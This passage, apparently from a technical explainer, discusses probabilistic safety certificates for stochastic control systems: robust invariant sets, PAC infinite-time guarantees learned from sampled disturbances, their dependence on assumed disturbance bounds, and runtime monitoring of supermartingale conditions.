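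Much of the literature therefore sets a finite horizon and lets the function rise by up to c per step on average. Such a function is called a c-martingale. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in unsafe states. Its looser conditions give tighter bounds, but still only for a finite horizon.

The sampled walk avoids the slack because an error in the estimated probability changes the average of V only in proportion to V. If the probability of an upward step is at least 0.637, (2/3)^n falls by at least 3% per step on average, which leaves a margin at every position. A fixed margin, such as a fall of at least 0.001 per step, would also absorb a small sampling error, but V would eventually become negative if it kept falling by a fixed amount, so the run must at some point enter a set of states where the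 condition is no longer needed.

### A set that the system cannot leave

A robust invariant set is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave, whatever disturbance occurs. Once a run enters such a set, it can no longer fail, so the slack stops accumulating. If runs take at most L steps on average to enter the set or fail, the chance of ever failing is at most V(x₀) + cL. With L = 1,000 in the example above, this bound is 0.002.

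Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that a system has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region forever from some starting point if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set. They assume that the analyst knows the equations of motion and the set of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is, and that every part of the disturbance set has positive probability. If the region contains no robust invariant set, then from each state in the region some sequence of disturbances leads out, and the chance of leaving within a fixed number of steps is never below some positive value. By the block argument from the section on fixed horizons, the system is then certain to leave eventually.

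Their method first computes a robust invariant set from the equations alone. It then uses sampled disturbances to find a function that grows by at least a fixed factor per step until the run enters the set. Since the function has an upper limit, the run must enter within some number of steps K. If the function has m coefficients and the program uses at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

samples, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, each step goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The exponent counts only the steps before the run enters the set, so it does not grow with the length of the deployment.

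In one example, a point moves in a disc of radius 1 and fails if it leaves. Each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1 but is usually within 0.15 of zero. In the worst case, d = 1, the factor is 0.9 + r². This is at most 1 if r² is at most 0.1, so the inner tenth of the disc by area is a robust invariant set. From anywhere else in the disc, enough worst-case disturbances in a row would drive the point out.

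A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has up to 15 coefficients, so with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001 the formula requires 1,528 samples. The computation took 179 seconds. For a point that starts 0.45 from the centre, K is 2, so the probability of staying in the disc forever is at least 0.97², or 0.9409. The earlier finite-time method of Wu, Wagner and colleagues guarantees a probability of only 0.97 per step, so its overall bound falls below 0.05 after 100 steps.

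The guarantee is weaker over larger regions. On average over three repetitions, the method guaranteed a probability of at least 0.8 for 43% of the disc and at least 0.5 for 74%. For a system with six state variables, it took 519 seconds and guaranteed at least 0.8 for only 19% of the safe region.

Not knowing the distribution also makes the bound much looser. An analyst who knew the distribution of d in this example could use the supermartingale certificate V = r²⁰, which decreases on average at every step inside the disc and is at least 1 outside. From a distance of 0.45, it bounds the chance of ever leaving the disc by about one in eight million, compared with 6% for the sampled certificate.

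### What the guarantee depends on

Wu, Ong and Xue describe their method as the first to give PAC guarantees of infinite-time safety when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. They contrast it with statistical methods that sample whole trajectories, which only cover behavior up to the simulated horizon. Their method can support a claim about unlimited time from finitely many samples because each sample is a single disturbance, and the system's equations determine its effect in every state.

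The objection is that the samples do not test the unlimited part of the claim, which rests on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose a heating system's deviation from its target temperature halves at every step and then changes by a random amount between −1 and 1. A deviation of at most 2 can never grow beyond 2, so a system that fails at 3 appears to be safe forever. But if a shock of 5 occurs on average once in a billion steps, it causes failure from any of these states, so the system is certain to fail eventually. A million sampled disturbances would miss the shock with probability 99.9%.

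Whether this objection is serious depends on where the limit on disturbances comes from. A motor's maximum torque may follow from its design, but a finite weather record cannot establish the strongest possible gust of wind. The same question applies to Lipschitz constants, because a function can change sharply between two sample points, and to the equations of motion, which the samples of disturbances cannot confirm.

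Some of the researchers who developed learned certificates make a similar point. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) write that the guarantees depend on a model fixed at design time and may not hold if the real environment differs from it. They propose to keep testing the one-step condition after deployment.

One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target at each step or slips back by the same distance. The certificate assumes that it slips with probability 1/4. A monitor could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.375 after every slip and by 0.875 after every forward step, and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the assumption is correct, the stake stays the same on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the robot operates. If a slope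 increases the probability of slipping to 1/2, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 50 steps.

The 1% limit applies to false alarms, and there is no such limit on missed or late alarms. The monitor tests the condition only in states the system visits, and it needs time to gather evidence. In the heating system, the shock of 5 would cause a failure in a single step, before a monitor could give a warning.
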